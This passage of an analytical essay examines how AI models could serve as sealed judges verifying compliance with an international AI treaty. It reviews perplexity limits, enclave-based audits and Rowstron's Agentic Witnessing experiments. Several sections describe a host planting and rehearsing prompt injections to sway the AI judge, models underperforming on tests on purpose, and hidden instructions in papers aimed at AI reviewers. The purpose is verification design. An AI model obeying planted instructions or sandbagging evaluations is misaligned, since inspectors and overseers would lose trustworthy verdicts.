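The problems Kaplan raises are harder to fix. Loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, at 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures come from another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's pretraining score would have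 allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily worsen its score without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

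That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler ones might not be. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. They also doubt that "gaming" always has a clear meaning. A developer might change how its model divides text into tokens, or train it to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the score. The judge would then have to decide why the developer made the change, which is a more open-ended question than how two numbers compare.

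Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, partly because they expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. That is reasonable to hope for among companies that want the standard to work. Between rival states, though, the host may be looking for ways to game the limit, and amending a treaty can take years.

Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tests could produce scores for the first two, provided the model does not underperform on purpose. The third requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without AI, and two honest teams could reach very different estimates.

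### Training a model or only running it

Under the MIRI draft, monitors would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. A judge could be asked, "Between 1 January and 30 June, did any job on the declared cluster change a model's weights?"

The judge would need the list of jobs, the code and settings for each, and copies of the weights from before and after. It would check whether a program calculates changes to the weights and saves them. This question has a definite answer, but finding it might require tracing the code through thousands of badly named files, and only testing can show how often an AI judge would do that correctly.

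Reinforcement learning is a good borderline case. A model attempts thousands of problems, a grader scores the attempts, and another program uses the scores to change the weights. Producing the attempts can take much of the computing, and it looks like ordinary use of a model. A host could produce the attempts at one site and update the weights at another, and the true answer to the question for the first site would be "no".

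The parties could extend the question with "or produce data that anyone later used to change a model's weights", but then running a customer service chatbot counts as training if its developer uses the conversations to improve the next version. The judge also can't answer in July if the developer won't decide until October whether to use the conversations.

The list of approved methods is probably easier to apply, because the judge can compare the code with a written description. But engineers constantly adjust settings and combine old techniques, so the parties would have to agree on how large a change makes a method new.

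### Judging what research is for

The research restriction is the hardest rule to turn into a yes-or-no question. One version is "Between 1 January and 30 June, did any project at this laboratory aim to make general-purpose AI models more capable?"

To answer this, the judge would need research proposals, internal messages, experimental results and perhaps records of who worked on what, as well as code. It would also need to recognise permitted work, because the MIRI draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

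Suppose a self-driving team finds a way to train its vision system on a tenth of the usual data, and the method works just as well for language models. If the question is whether the team aimed at a forbidden capability, the answer is "no", but the laboratory now has what the treaty was meant to prevent. A question about possible effects covers this project, but it also covers better data cleaning and perhaps safety research into how models reason, since that research can show developers how to improve the models.

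Scher and colleagues would enforce this restriction through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. An interviewer can ask people what they were trying to achieve and compare their accounts. An AI judge that sees only files cannot do this, and staff can word those files to suit the question the judge must answer.

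### Projects that nobody declared

All these questions are about the host's declared sites or records, so no verdict can show that the host has declared everything. Two states could load identical files into the sealed environment even if one had declared everything and the other had a secret data centre that none of the files mention. The judge would have the same evidence in both cases, so it would have no basis for giving different verdicts. Neither a more intelligent judge nor proof that every file is genuine would change this.

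The records can still reveal a secret project and lead to a "not compliant" verdict. For example, a judge might find a model with abilities that its logged training does not explain, or a message that refers to a cluster missing from the records. But a careful host would keep the secret project's records separate from the rest, so a "compliant" verdict cannot show that no such project exists.

Better wording can narrow the gap. If the parties have a register of chips, they can ask whether the records account for every hour of every chip on it. The remaining risk is chips missing from the register, which people outside the sealed environment would have to find. Scher and colleagues would combine supply chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored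 facilities. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²², so a cluster that small could support research but not a large training run.

Anthropic's disclosure makes the search look harder. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s for three months, and one of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called the news bad for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. One commenter concluded that covert projects must be easier than the planners of one proposed pause had assumed. Another, Vladimir Nesov, objected that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and noted that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. That caution is fair, but the disclosure would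 still encourage a state planning a secret project.

### The case for vaguer questions

If the question is precise, a host can stop just short of the limit, at 9 × 10²³ operations, or move half of a training process to another building, and still correctly be judged "compliant". A capable judge could instead be asked whether the host has made a serious effort to get around the limit on training, which is closer to the purpose of the treaty.

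Domestic law often includes rules that depend on purpose. For example, many countries let tax authorities disregard an arrangement that follows the letter of the law if its main purpose is to avoid tax. Such a rule discourages people from going right up to the legal limit, because they can't be sure where it is. It also stays useful for longer than a numerical limit as technology changes. An AI inspector that understands the training code could recognise a training run split to stay under a limit, or a sabotaged perplexity score, even if the treaty's negotiators had foreseen neither trick.

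Tax courts publish their reasons, so people can learn from past cases what a rule means, and a higher court can correct a bad decision. The parties learn almost nothing from a sealed AI judge that releases only one word. A host that receives "not compliant" may not know which project to stop, and may conclude that the judge is biased. The inspecting party would have to accuse a rival on the basis of an opinion it can't explain.

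If both sides agreed on the answers to the imaginary case files before the treaty took effect, the files could serve as precedent, and the parties could test the judge against them. The host would then have a fair idea of how a vague question applies to ordinary projects. It would know less about how the question applies to new kinds of project, which are the most likely to cause a dispute.

Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the inspector treats every technical anomaly as cheating, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. A vague question would fit into this procedure if its permitted answers were "no concern" and "look further". The parties could keep "not compliant" for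 questions on which their own specialists agree. A host would accept a vague question more easily on those terms, though every further look would reveal some of its secrets.

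## Google's proposal to use a language model as a trusted third party

Two parties who have agreed on a question and the permitted answers still need someone to read the evidence. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google propose giving this job to a language model. They call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME).

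Their first example is an old puzzle from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will tell the other how much money they have. They agree on four things:

- a model, such as Google's Gemma, which anyone can download
- a prompt telling the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- the allowed inputs, which are two 32-bit whole numbers
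- the allowed outputs, which are the words "first" and "second".

Each millionaire enters a number, and the model outputs only one of the two words. Cryptographers have had ways to compare fortunes this way without AI since 1982. But a language model becomes useful for semantic questions, which nobody can write as a formula.

### The aim and the three conditions

In the general case, n parties hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), where F is an agreed function. In an AI inspection, the host's records would be x₁, the treaty question would define F, and y would be the verdict. If the inspector kept some of its tests secret, those would be x₂.

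The result has to be correct, meaning that y is what F gives for that data. It also has to be private, which cryptographers usually take to mean that no party learns anything about another's data beyond what the answer reveals. Complete privacy is impossible because the poorer millionaire learns from the answer that the other has more.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a model with this work. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. The parties must fix in advance what information can go in and out, and must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough to do the task to a standard all the parties accept.

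The proposal describes a hypothetical machine whose design would nearly guarantee the first two conditions. A manufacturer builds the model into a chip, and the parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. The machine's memory is erased when the power goes off, a metal cage blocks radio signals, and the only possible output is a number from one to ten.

No such machine existed in January 2025, and the paper describes all three conditions as only partly achievable then. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, so operators would have had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses. The chips also did not protect data in their memory as well as ordinary processors with TEEs did. To verify everything running in a TEE, the parties would have needed to see all the code, including proprietary libraries and the model itself. In practice,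 this meant using an open model, which a host could use to rehearse its prompt injections. There was also no robust method for checking that a model would behave as intended.

Better chips could solve some of these problems, but Shumailov and colleagues say the guarantees would still be heuristic, resting on reasonable assumptions about the model and its surroundings rather than mathematical proof. They think this is partly unavoidable because human language is imprecise, and a request in words may not correspond to any exact function F. Open-ended treaty rules have this problem because, when specialists disagree about a case, there is no agreed F for the judge to compute.

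One of the paper's examples resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to check that a company protects its customers' data, for instance by encrypting stored passwords. A model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". The suggested question is whether the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers if someone broke in. Two engineers could easily disagree on the answer for a company that scrambles its passwords with an outdated method. The system notifies both sides only if the answer is "YES", which may suit a domestic regulator. Between rival states, silence could also mean that the inspection never ran, so the system would need to send a signed "NO".

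In the paper's only experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to check proposed three-colour colourings of a thousand small random networks. A colouring was correct if no two connected points had the same colour. The model recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings. Its overall accuracy was 35 per cent, and 83 per cent of its "YES" answers were right. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the colourings were correct, so always answering "YES" would have been right about twice as often. If "YES" had meant "compliant", the model would have wrongly flagged most compliant hosts.

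That result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, and a few lines of ordinary code can do the task perfectly. The model was better at writing such code than at checking the colourings itself.

### From statistics to answers about particular documents

Google has since put a language model inside a TEE to read real private data, but the system produces statistics rather than compliance verdicts. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes the system, which measures how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones. A Gemma model sorts transcripts into categories such as "reminder" or "business meeting", and analysts see only counts with random noise added. According to conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, the system runs a small version of Gemma on ordinary processors and can handle about 100,000 inputs per batch.

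Adding noise to a count can hide one person among thousands, because a slightly wrong count is still useful. But an inspection has one host and one verdict, and noise would sometimes make a correct verdict wrong.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) address questions about particular private documents. They credit Shumailov and colleagues with the idea and describe their system as its first design and implementation. The system runs open models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, both in their protected modes.

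Google's researchers tested the proposal on three applications. In the first, one party holds a private document and others ask questions about it. In the second, several parties each hold a private set of records and want to learn only which categories their records have in common. For instance, two banks could learn that both had flagged shell companies without naming any accounts. In the third, people query a private database.

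Unlike the millionaires' model, this one answers in free text, so a cleverly worded question might get it to repeat something private. Duddu and He try to prevent this in two stages. The first is latent adversarial training. An algorithm repeatedly disturbs the numbers inside the model in the way most likely to make it reveal a protected item, and training then adjusts the model to withhold the item anyway. In the second stage, another model, Qwen3-8B, reads each answer before release and rewrites it to remove any private details it finds.

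The table shows how often hostile questions made the system repeat a protected item word for word. Each range covers the three main models that Duddu and He tested, which had seven to nine billion weights.

| Application | No defences | Training only | Training and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 57–100% | 11–18% | 1% |
| Categories in common | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Questions to a database | 79–100% | 3–23% | 0–3% |

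A TEE alone is not enough, as the left-hand column shows. It keeps outsiders from looking in but does not stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers. Training did not always help either. When questions asked the Gemma model to describe or spell out items in the database, training raised leakage from 61 to 89 per cent, and the monitor brought it down to 5 per cent.

The low figures in the right-hand column may be too optimistic. Duddu and He used an automatic tool to mark the private items (names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers). If the tool missed an item, the system did not protect it and the experiment did not count its release as a leak, so they call their results a lower bound on leakage. They also measured paraphrased leaks, which stayed at or below 5 per cent with both defences. But another copy of Qwen3-8B scored these, and it could well have missed the same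 paraphrases as the monitor.

An AI laboratory would find it harder to mark its secrets than to mark names and dates, because a valuable training method might be spread over twenty files, with no single line that reveals it. Restricting the judge to a few fixed answers, such as "compliant", is a simpler defence because those answers cannot contain code. The defences for free-text answers would matter more if governments insisted on reasons for a verdict.

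The defences reduce accuracy somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, scores on the document questions fell by 0.01 to 0.02, to between 0.62 and 0.80. The largest drop was in the second application, where Gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On unrelated tests of knowledge and common sense, the models' scores fell by up to about five percentage points.

They also take time. The main model took two to three seconds to answer a question about a document, the monitor added about nine seconds, and a rewrite took another 29 seconds. Fingerprinting the weights took about a minute at the start, and attestation added almost no time after that.

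The database application was slower because the model reads every record in a fixed order for each batch of questions, so that someone watching which records it opens can't guess what a question is about. An AI inspector with secret tests would need similar protection, or the host could learn what it was looking for from the files it opened. But at two to three seconds a record, reading 100,000 records would take more than two days on this equipment, and Duddu and He consider larger databases impractical for their method.

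The experiments measured attempts to extract secrets, but not a host's attempts to change the answer. The six requirements for the system also do not include statelessness, although it came first on Google's list.

Their design also assumes that every party trusts the chipmakers, which in the prototype are the American companies Intel and Nvidia. Two hospitals might accept that, but a Chinese laboratory facing a US inspection would have to trust two companies under US jurisdiction. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks on the chips from their study.

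### Running a fixed test on a secret model

Other projects use the same kind of enclave (another word for a TEE) without an AI judge. The parties agree on a test beforehand, and the enclave runs it on a model whose weights stay secret.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step procedure. First, the developer can compress the model to fit the enclave, which signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. Next, the developer loads the encrypted weights, the auditor loads the encrypted test, and the enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score. Later, a user can check that the model answering their questions is the one that earned the score. This check would matter in a treaty too, because a host could otherwise submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one.

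The University of Cambridge team tried this on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. It scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The enclave ran only on ordinary processors, which made it about a hundred times slower and made each word fragment about 22 times as expensive. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost again.

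Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several chip makers' equipment when the parties trust different makers, and letting each party choose which signature to believe. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, since a thief needs to break only one of the machines. If the United States and China each insisted on a domestically made chip, the host's weights would have to be loaded onto a chip made by its rival.

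Enclaves on AI chips avoid most of this slowdown. OpenMined's trial with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic had already used one in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the enclave slowed the computation by less than 5 per cent. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Each side first gave the other an invented version of its files, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real ones. The process took 28 minutes, and computation took 71 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though they were all on the same call and no real secrets were at stake.

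Two years later, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that used real secrets, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite running on an H100 enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supplied unpublished prompts from a collection owned by the industry group MLCommons, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the main purpose was to keep test questions out of a model's training data.

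Both sides in such a test may also have secret code, which makes it hard for either to approve what will run. Even the most valuable AI program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are not themselves secret. The proposed solution therefore lets the owner black out parts of the program if the enclave guarantees that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This protects the evaluator's prompts but doesn't show what the hidden code does, so a dishonest developer could still use permitted operations to make a model's answers look safer than they are.

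In the Gemini test, Google could not meet even this standard. Rewriting its software to use only public components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system from its published source, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They were tolerable in a cooperative trial, but between rivals, the host would be helping to vouch for the machine that inspects it.

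### What an AI judge would add to a fixed test

All these tests measure how a finished model behaves. They cannot show whether its developer trained it on forbidden data or what a research project was for. An AI judge might work out both from the records.

An AI judge could also grade a model's test answers inside the enclave and release only the total score. AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's answers and graded them by hand, which did little harm because Google already sells the model. But if a government tested an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons, the answers might be the most sensitive material involved.

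A language model could also read the code that AVERI had to accept without reading. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could examine proprietary software as part of attestation and report whether the software breaks the user's conditions. They call the result a "soft guarantee". It would be better than no inspection, as long as the code contained no prompt injection.

With a fixed test, both sides can read the script and work out what score any set of answers will receive. A signature proving that the script ran therefore leaves almost no question about how the score was produced. Duddu and He's system can provide a similar signature for a judge, showing that a particular model produced a particular answer from particular files and instructions. But the signature would still be valid if the model had misread the files, and running the model again might repeat the mistake.

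The parties could limit this loss by giving the judge less to decide. To check the limit on training operations, the judge could find the relevant entries in badly organised logs, and a short program approved by both sides would add them up. This would prevent arithmetic errors, though the judge might still overlook a training run.

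## Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor tested on 21 codebases

The closest working example of an AI inspector is the system in *Agentic Witnessing* (April 2026), by Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The system answers an outsider's questions about private files without revealing the files. Rowstron tested it on the software behind academic papers. Reviewers often want to check that this software does what the paper describes, but authors can't always release it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar plan for AI agents, in which a model in an enclave reads an agent's secret code and releases only a score for how far to trust it.

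### How an audit runs

The host first computes a fingerprint of every file, then one fingerprint of the whole list. It also signs a ticket that limits the audit, for example to 40 questions in total and 50 file requests per question.

The host starts the AI judge, which Rowstron calls the auditor, in an enclave. The judge's source code is public, so both sides can use remote attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The attestation also covers a key that the judge has just created and uses to sign its answers. The host then sends its signed list of fingerprints to the judge.

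A language model working for the inspector starts with a broad question, such as whether the code implements what a paper describes. It breaks this into small yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the last answer. In the main tests, the model asked roughly eight small questions for every broad one.

To answer a small question, the judge can list the host's files, search them or read one. It made about 16 such requests per question in the tests. Whenever a file arrives, the judge computes its fingerprint and stops the audit if the fingerprint doesn't match the list, so the host can't rewrite a file once the audit has begun. The judge may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. With 40 questions, the answers can reveal at most about 80 bits.

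Every request and reply goes into a signed chain. The judge and the host each keep a running fingerprint, which they update at every step:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the judge's latest request and aᵢ is the host's reply. The starting value, H₀, combines the fingerprint of the file list with the ticket. Since each value depends on the one before it, changing any message would change every later fingerprint.

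The host must countersign each answer before the inspector receives a certificate for it. The host sees the answer before signing, so it could refuse to sign one it doesn't like. A treaty would have to count a refusal as a failed inspection.

At the end, the judge writes a full log of what it read, what it concluded and why, and encrypts the log with the host's key. Both sides get a copy, but only the host can open it. The inspector's agent has only the one-word answers and writes its own conclusion from them.

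Rowstron also checked the design with two programs that search for flaws in protocols. The programs proved, for example, that someone intercepting the messages can't obtain the files, and that a host can't plant text during an audit and still get a clean certificate unless the record includes that text. The proofs cover only the messages, not the judge's reading of the files.

### What the 21 audits found

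Rowstron chose 21 published systems from 2019 to 2025 with public code, treated the code as secret, and had the inspector's agent ask five broad questions about each. Audits took 20 to 85 minutes, with an average of about 56. Rowstron then repeated all the audits, but gave the agent a paper chosen at random from the other projects.

| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
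| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Is the code complete, and is there evidence that it works? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

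With the wrong paper, all 42 answers to the first two questions were "no", as they should have been. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 were "yes", so the system was not just answering "no" every time and can clearly tell one project from another. This test is easy because a random paper describes a completely different program, whereas a state breaking a treaty would be more likely to change a small part of a legal project. Even on these easy cases, 42 correct answers in a row are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 7 per cent.

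The best evidence on small differences between a paper and its code came by accident. An early draft of Rowstron's paper described limits on the number of questions before the code included them. The system audited the draft against the code and reported that the limits were missing. Rowstron found this so accurate that the audits became a way to keep the paper and the code consistent. This is only one case, and nobody was trying to hide the gap.

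With the right paper, five answers to the first two questions were not "yes". Rowstron read the explanations and thought they looked correct. For example, ALPS changes how the Linux operating system allocates processor time, but its public code lacked the modified parts of Linux. FwdLLM trains models on phones, but its public code contained no phone software. StreamBox, which accounts for two of the five answers, seemed to be little more than a skeleton.

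In the remaining case, Sarathi-Serve, the judge could not find the experiments behind the published results. The inspector's agent noted that the paper names a separate version of the code for reproducing them, and the judge had apparently received a different version. If so, the "no" was correct for the files the judge had but misleading about the authors. An honest host who loaded the wrong folder could fail an audit in the same way.

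Rowstron had also expected the agent to answer "yes" when asked whether the code was complete and working, and concedes that some of the four "no" answers could easily have been "yes". FwdLLM's code seemed complete and came with tests, but the agent answered "no" because it found no proof that anyone had run them.

As another check, Rowstron gave the code, papers and questions to Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, which could read everything freely. Gemini agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disputed 11 of the other 63. In three of those 11 cases, it gave the same one-word answer but disagreed with the reasons. For instance, Gemini and the auditing agent both found that a project called bpftime was complete and tested, but the agent's explanation named the wrong main programming language and missed the actual tests. The agent never sees the files and has to build its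 explanation from one-word answers, so it can reach the right overall answer but get the details wrong.

Some of the disagreements were about plain facts. The agent concluded that a project called Apparate had no documentation and no list of the other software it needs, while Gemini CLI found both. A list of the project's files should show which was right.

The many agreements are weaker evidence than they look, because Gemini CLI had the system's verdicts as it worked and both used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong about 5 per cent of the test items, and the panel was worth only about two independent votes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for the effect. If two auditors each miss 20 per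 cent of problems and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same problem 4 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12 per cent.

### Asking the same question twice

The last three questions do not mention the paper, so changing the paper should not have affected their answers. For those questions, the second run was in effect a repeat of the first, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed, or 29 per cent. Rowstron puts this at less than 20 per cent, apparently by dividing by all 105 answers, which include 42 about the paper, most of which were supposed to change. Fifteen of the 21 projects had at least one changed answer to the last three questions.

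Rowstron thinks the changed answers were borderline cases, and the wording of the questions explains some of them. The cryptography question has no good answer for a program without cryptography. StreamBox went from "no" to "yes" on it, although Gemini CLI found no cryptographic code there, and three other projects moved to "not applicable". Treaty negotiators could prevent this by agreeing on what the judge should answer when a question doesn't apply. The question about production quality would be harder to fix because it asks what "an average programmer" would think, and competent engineers could disagree about that too.

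AI judges also give varying verdicts when asked the same clear question repeatedly. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times, on the setting that should make their output most predictable. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13 per cent to about 10 per cent, depending on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average of 13.6 per cent in a similar experiment.

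An audit can vary more between repeats than a single comparison can, because opening a different file early can lead to different questions later. If each of eight small answers had a 4 per cent chance of changing, at least one would change in about 28 per cent of repeats, although a single change would not always alter the conclusion.

Findings about clear facts seem to be more consistent. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) describes five identical scans of the same code for security flaws. When models found a flaw on a reference list, they found it in all five scans 85 per cent of the time. Only 14 per cent of their additional reports appeared in all five scans, and half appeared in just one. This suggests that answers to Rowstron's first two questions might be more consistent than answers to the other three, but Rowstron did not repeat the questions with the right paper.

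An unstable judge gives an advantage to whichever side can ask for another run. Suppose a judge finds a particular violator compliant one time in five. If the host can demand up to three runs and keep the best result, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing. If the judge always runs five times and the majority decides, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. The separate votes could stay in the enclave, with only the majority verdict released. But repetition reduces only random errors, not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

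### What the prototype left out

The processor in Rowstron's computer did not support enclaves, so the tests simulated both the enclave and the chip's signature. The later prototype in *Auditor in a box* runs in a real enclave, with an open model inside it.

In Rowstron's tests, the judge sent what it read to Gemini, which did the reasoning on Google's computers. The design has the host supply the Gemini account. This arrangement kept the files from the inspector but showed them to Google, which Rowstron calls a significant compromise. A Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to agree to it. The chip's signature also could not prove which model had done the reasoning, because it covers only the small program in the enclave. The design allows for a small open model inside the enclave, but the tests used only Gemini. Rowstron expects AI companies to offer their best models in protected form soon.

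Nobody checked every answer by hand, so the experiment doesn't provide an accuracy rate. The papers and code were public, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training, but it would not have seen a laboratory's secret files. None of the developers had prepared their code to fool an AI judge. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, one question was whether anyone had made a high-quality attempt to extract secret information through the system. It found a basic script and judged the attempt low quality. Rowstron accepts that the self-audit's answers were correct.

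A dishonest host could also exploit the search tool, which it runs, by leaving a file out of the results. If the judge later opened that file, it could tell that an earlier search should have found it, and would stop the audit. This check is a good defence against planted text, which has no effect until the judge reads it, but it does much less against incriminating files, which the host would prefer the judge never to open. With 50 requests per question, the judge can't read all of a large codebase to look for omitted files.

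Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that even strong evidence about who could have altered a record does not show how much the record covers. Their example is a correct, signed fingerprint of a web page that was cut off halfway through downloading. They would attach to each record a statement of whether the reading was complete, what it was drawn from and what it left out. In an AI inspection, the statement could include the share of files that the judge opened. This would reveal slightly more information, but it would be worth including because "compliant" means much less if the judge read only 2 per cent of the code.

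The audited files might also differ from the code the host actually runs. As a partial remedy, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests putting the program's fingerprint in the audit certificate, so that an outsider can compare it with the fingerprint in a running program's attestation. For a treaty, this would work only on machines that support attestation and that the inspector knows about.

### Whether a signed record would deter a state

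Rowstron's system relies on deterring hosts from planting text rather than keeping that text from the judge, which has to read the files as they are. The host must plant the text before the audit starts, the text enters the signed chain when the judge reads it, and the host countersigns the chain. A host that cheats therefore creates lasting evidence against itself, and an inspector who became suspicious could take legal action. Rowstron believes a dishonest host would probably be caught, but the published experiments did not include any planted text.

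The argument is fairly convincing for companies. A court can order a company to decrypt its log, and the company's managers may fear a fraud case more than a failed audit. *Auditor in a box* similarly assumes that neither party wants to be caught cheating.

In an inspection between states, the host would keep the evidence of its own cheating. The inspector has fingerprints that reveal nothing and an encrypted log it can't open, and no court can force a government to hand over the key. The inspector would also have little reason to ask for the key, since a successful attack produces a "compliant" verdict that looks exactly like an honest one.

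The host can rehearse its attack even if the judge uses a commercial model rather than an open one, because the host has an account for the model and the judge's code is public. After a real audit, the host could also see from the decrypted log how the judge reacted. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) recommends that operators watch for failed attempts, because attackers usually have to refine their methods. Here, the failures would happen on the host's own computers, where the inspector can't see them.

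Rowstron suggests the inspector could ask the judge whether the files contain any sign of prompt injection. This might catch clumsy attempts, but the same text would also influence the judge's answer. David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and that filters for known phrases fail because there are endless ways to reword an attack. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

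Newer models are much harder to attack successfully. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time. One strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, rising to 63 per cent when the attacker had 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against the later Opus 5 within 15 attempts in only 2 per cent of cases. These results weaken the case for rejecting AI judges altogether, but a state could make thousands of attempts before an inspection and would need only one to succeed.

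Even if the inspector got the log open, planted text might not prove bad faith. AI laboratories collect examples of prompt injection to train their models to resist it, so an honest laboratory's files could contain many of them. A government accused of cheating could say the text was misfiled training data.

Some researchers have hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive in papers under their own names, where anyone could find them. In July 2025, The Japan Times reported that the newspaper Nikkei had found 17 such papers, by authors from 14 universities in eight countries. Some defended the practice as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers, according to heise's *Give only positive reviews*, while one co-author criticised it and promised to withdraw the paper. Seventeen is a tiny share of all research papers, so the risk of exposure may well have deterred others. But these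 authors were much easier to catch than a host with an encrypted log, and they had far less to gain than a state with a forbidden AI programme.

A signed record would be more useful if the host did not control the only key. The treaty could give a neutral body a copy of the key and have it open a few logs at random each year, even after clean verdicts. Governments often dismiss foreign intelligence as fabricated, but they would find it harder to dismiss a record they had signed. However, each opened log would show the neutral body the code that the judge had read, which the sealed environment was meant to prevent. The checks would also have to be frequent, because a state that needs only six more months to finish a forbidden project may not care what an inspector discovers in a year.

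## How much secret information a series of verdicts can leak

Frequent inspections make it harder for a state to hide a forbidden project, but they also give its rival more answers about its secrets. A single "compliant" reveals very little, but hundreds of answers to questions the inspector chose could reveal a lot. The parties therefore need a way to measure the total leakage and an agreed limit on it, called a leakage budget.

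### Measuring leakage in bits

One bit is the information in an answer that halves the possibilities, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails. A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit on average if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was expected. If p is the probability of "compliant", the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When compliance is 99 per cent likely, a verdict reveals about 0.08 bits on average, so 12 inspections would reveal about as much as one coin toss. A verdict of "compliant" reveals only 0.014 bits because everyone expected it, while "not compliant" reveals 6.6 bits. A treaty should aim for roughly this pattern, since an honest host gives away almost nothing.

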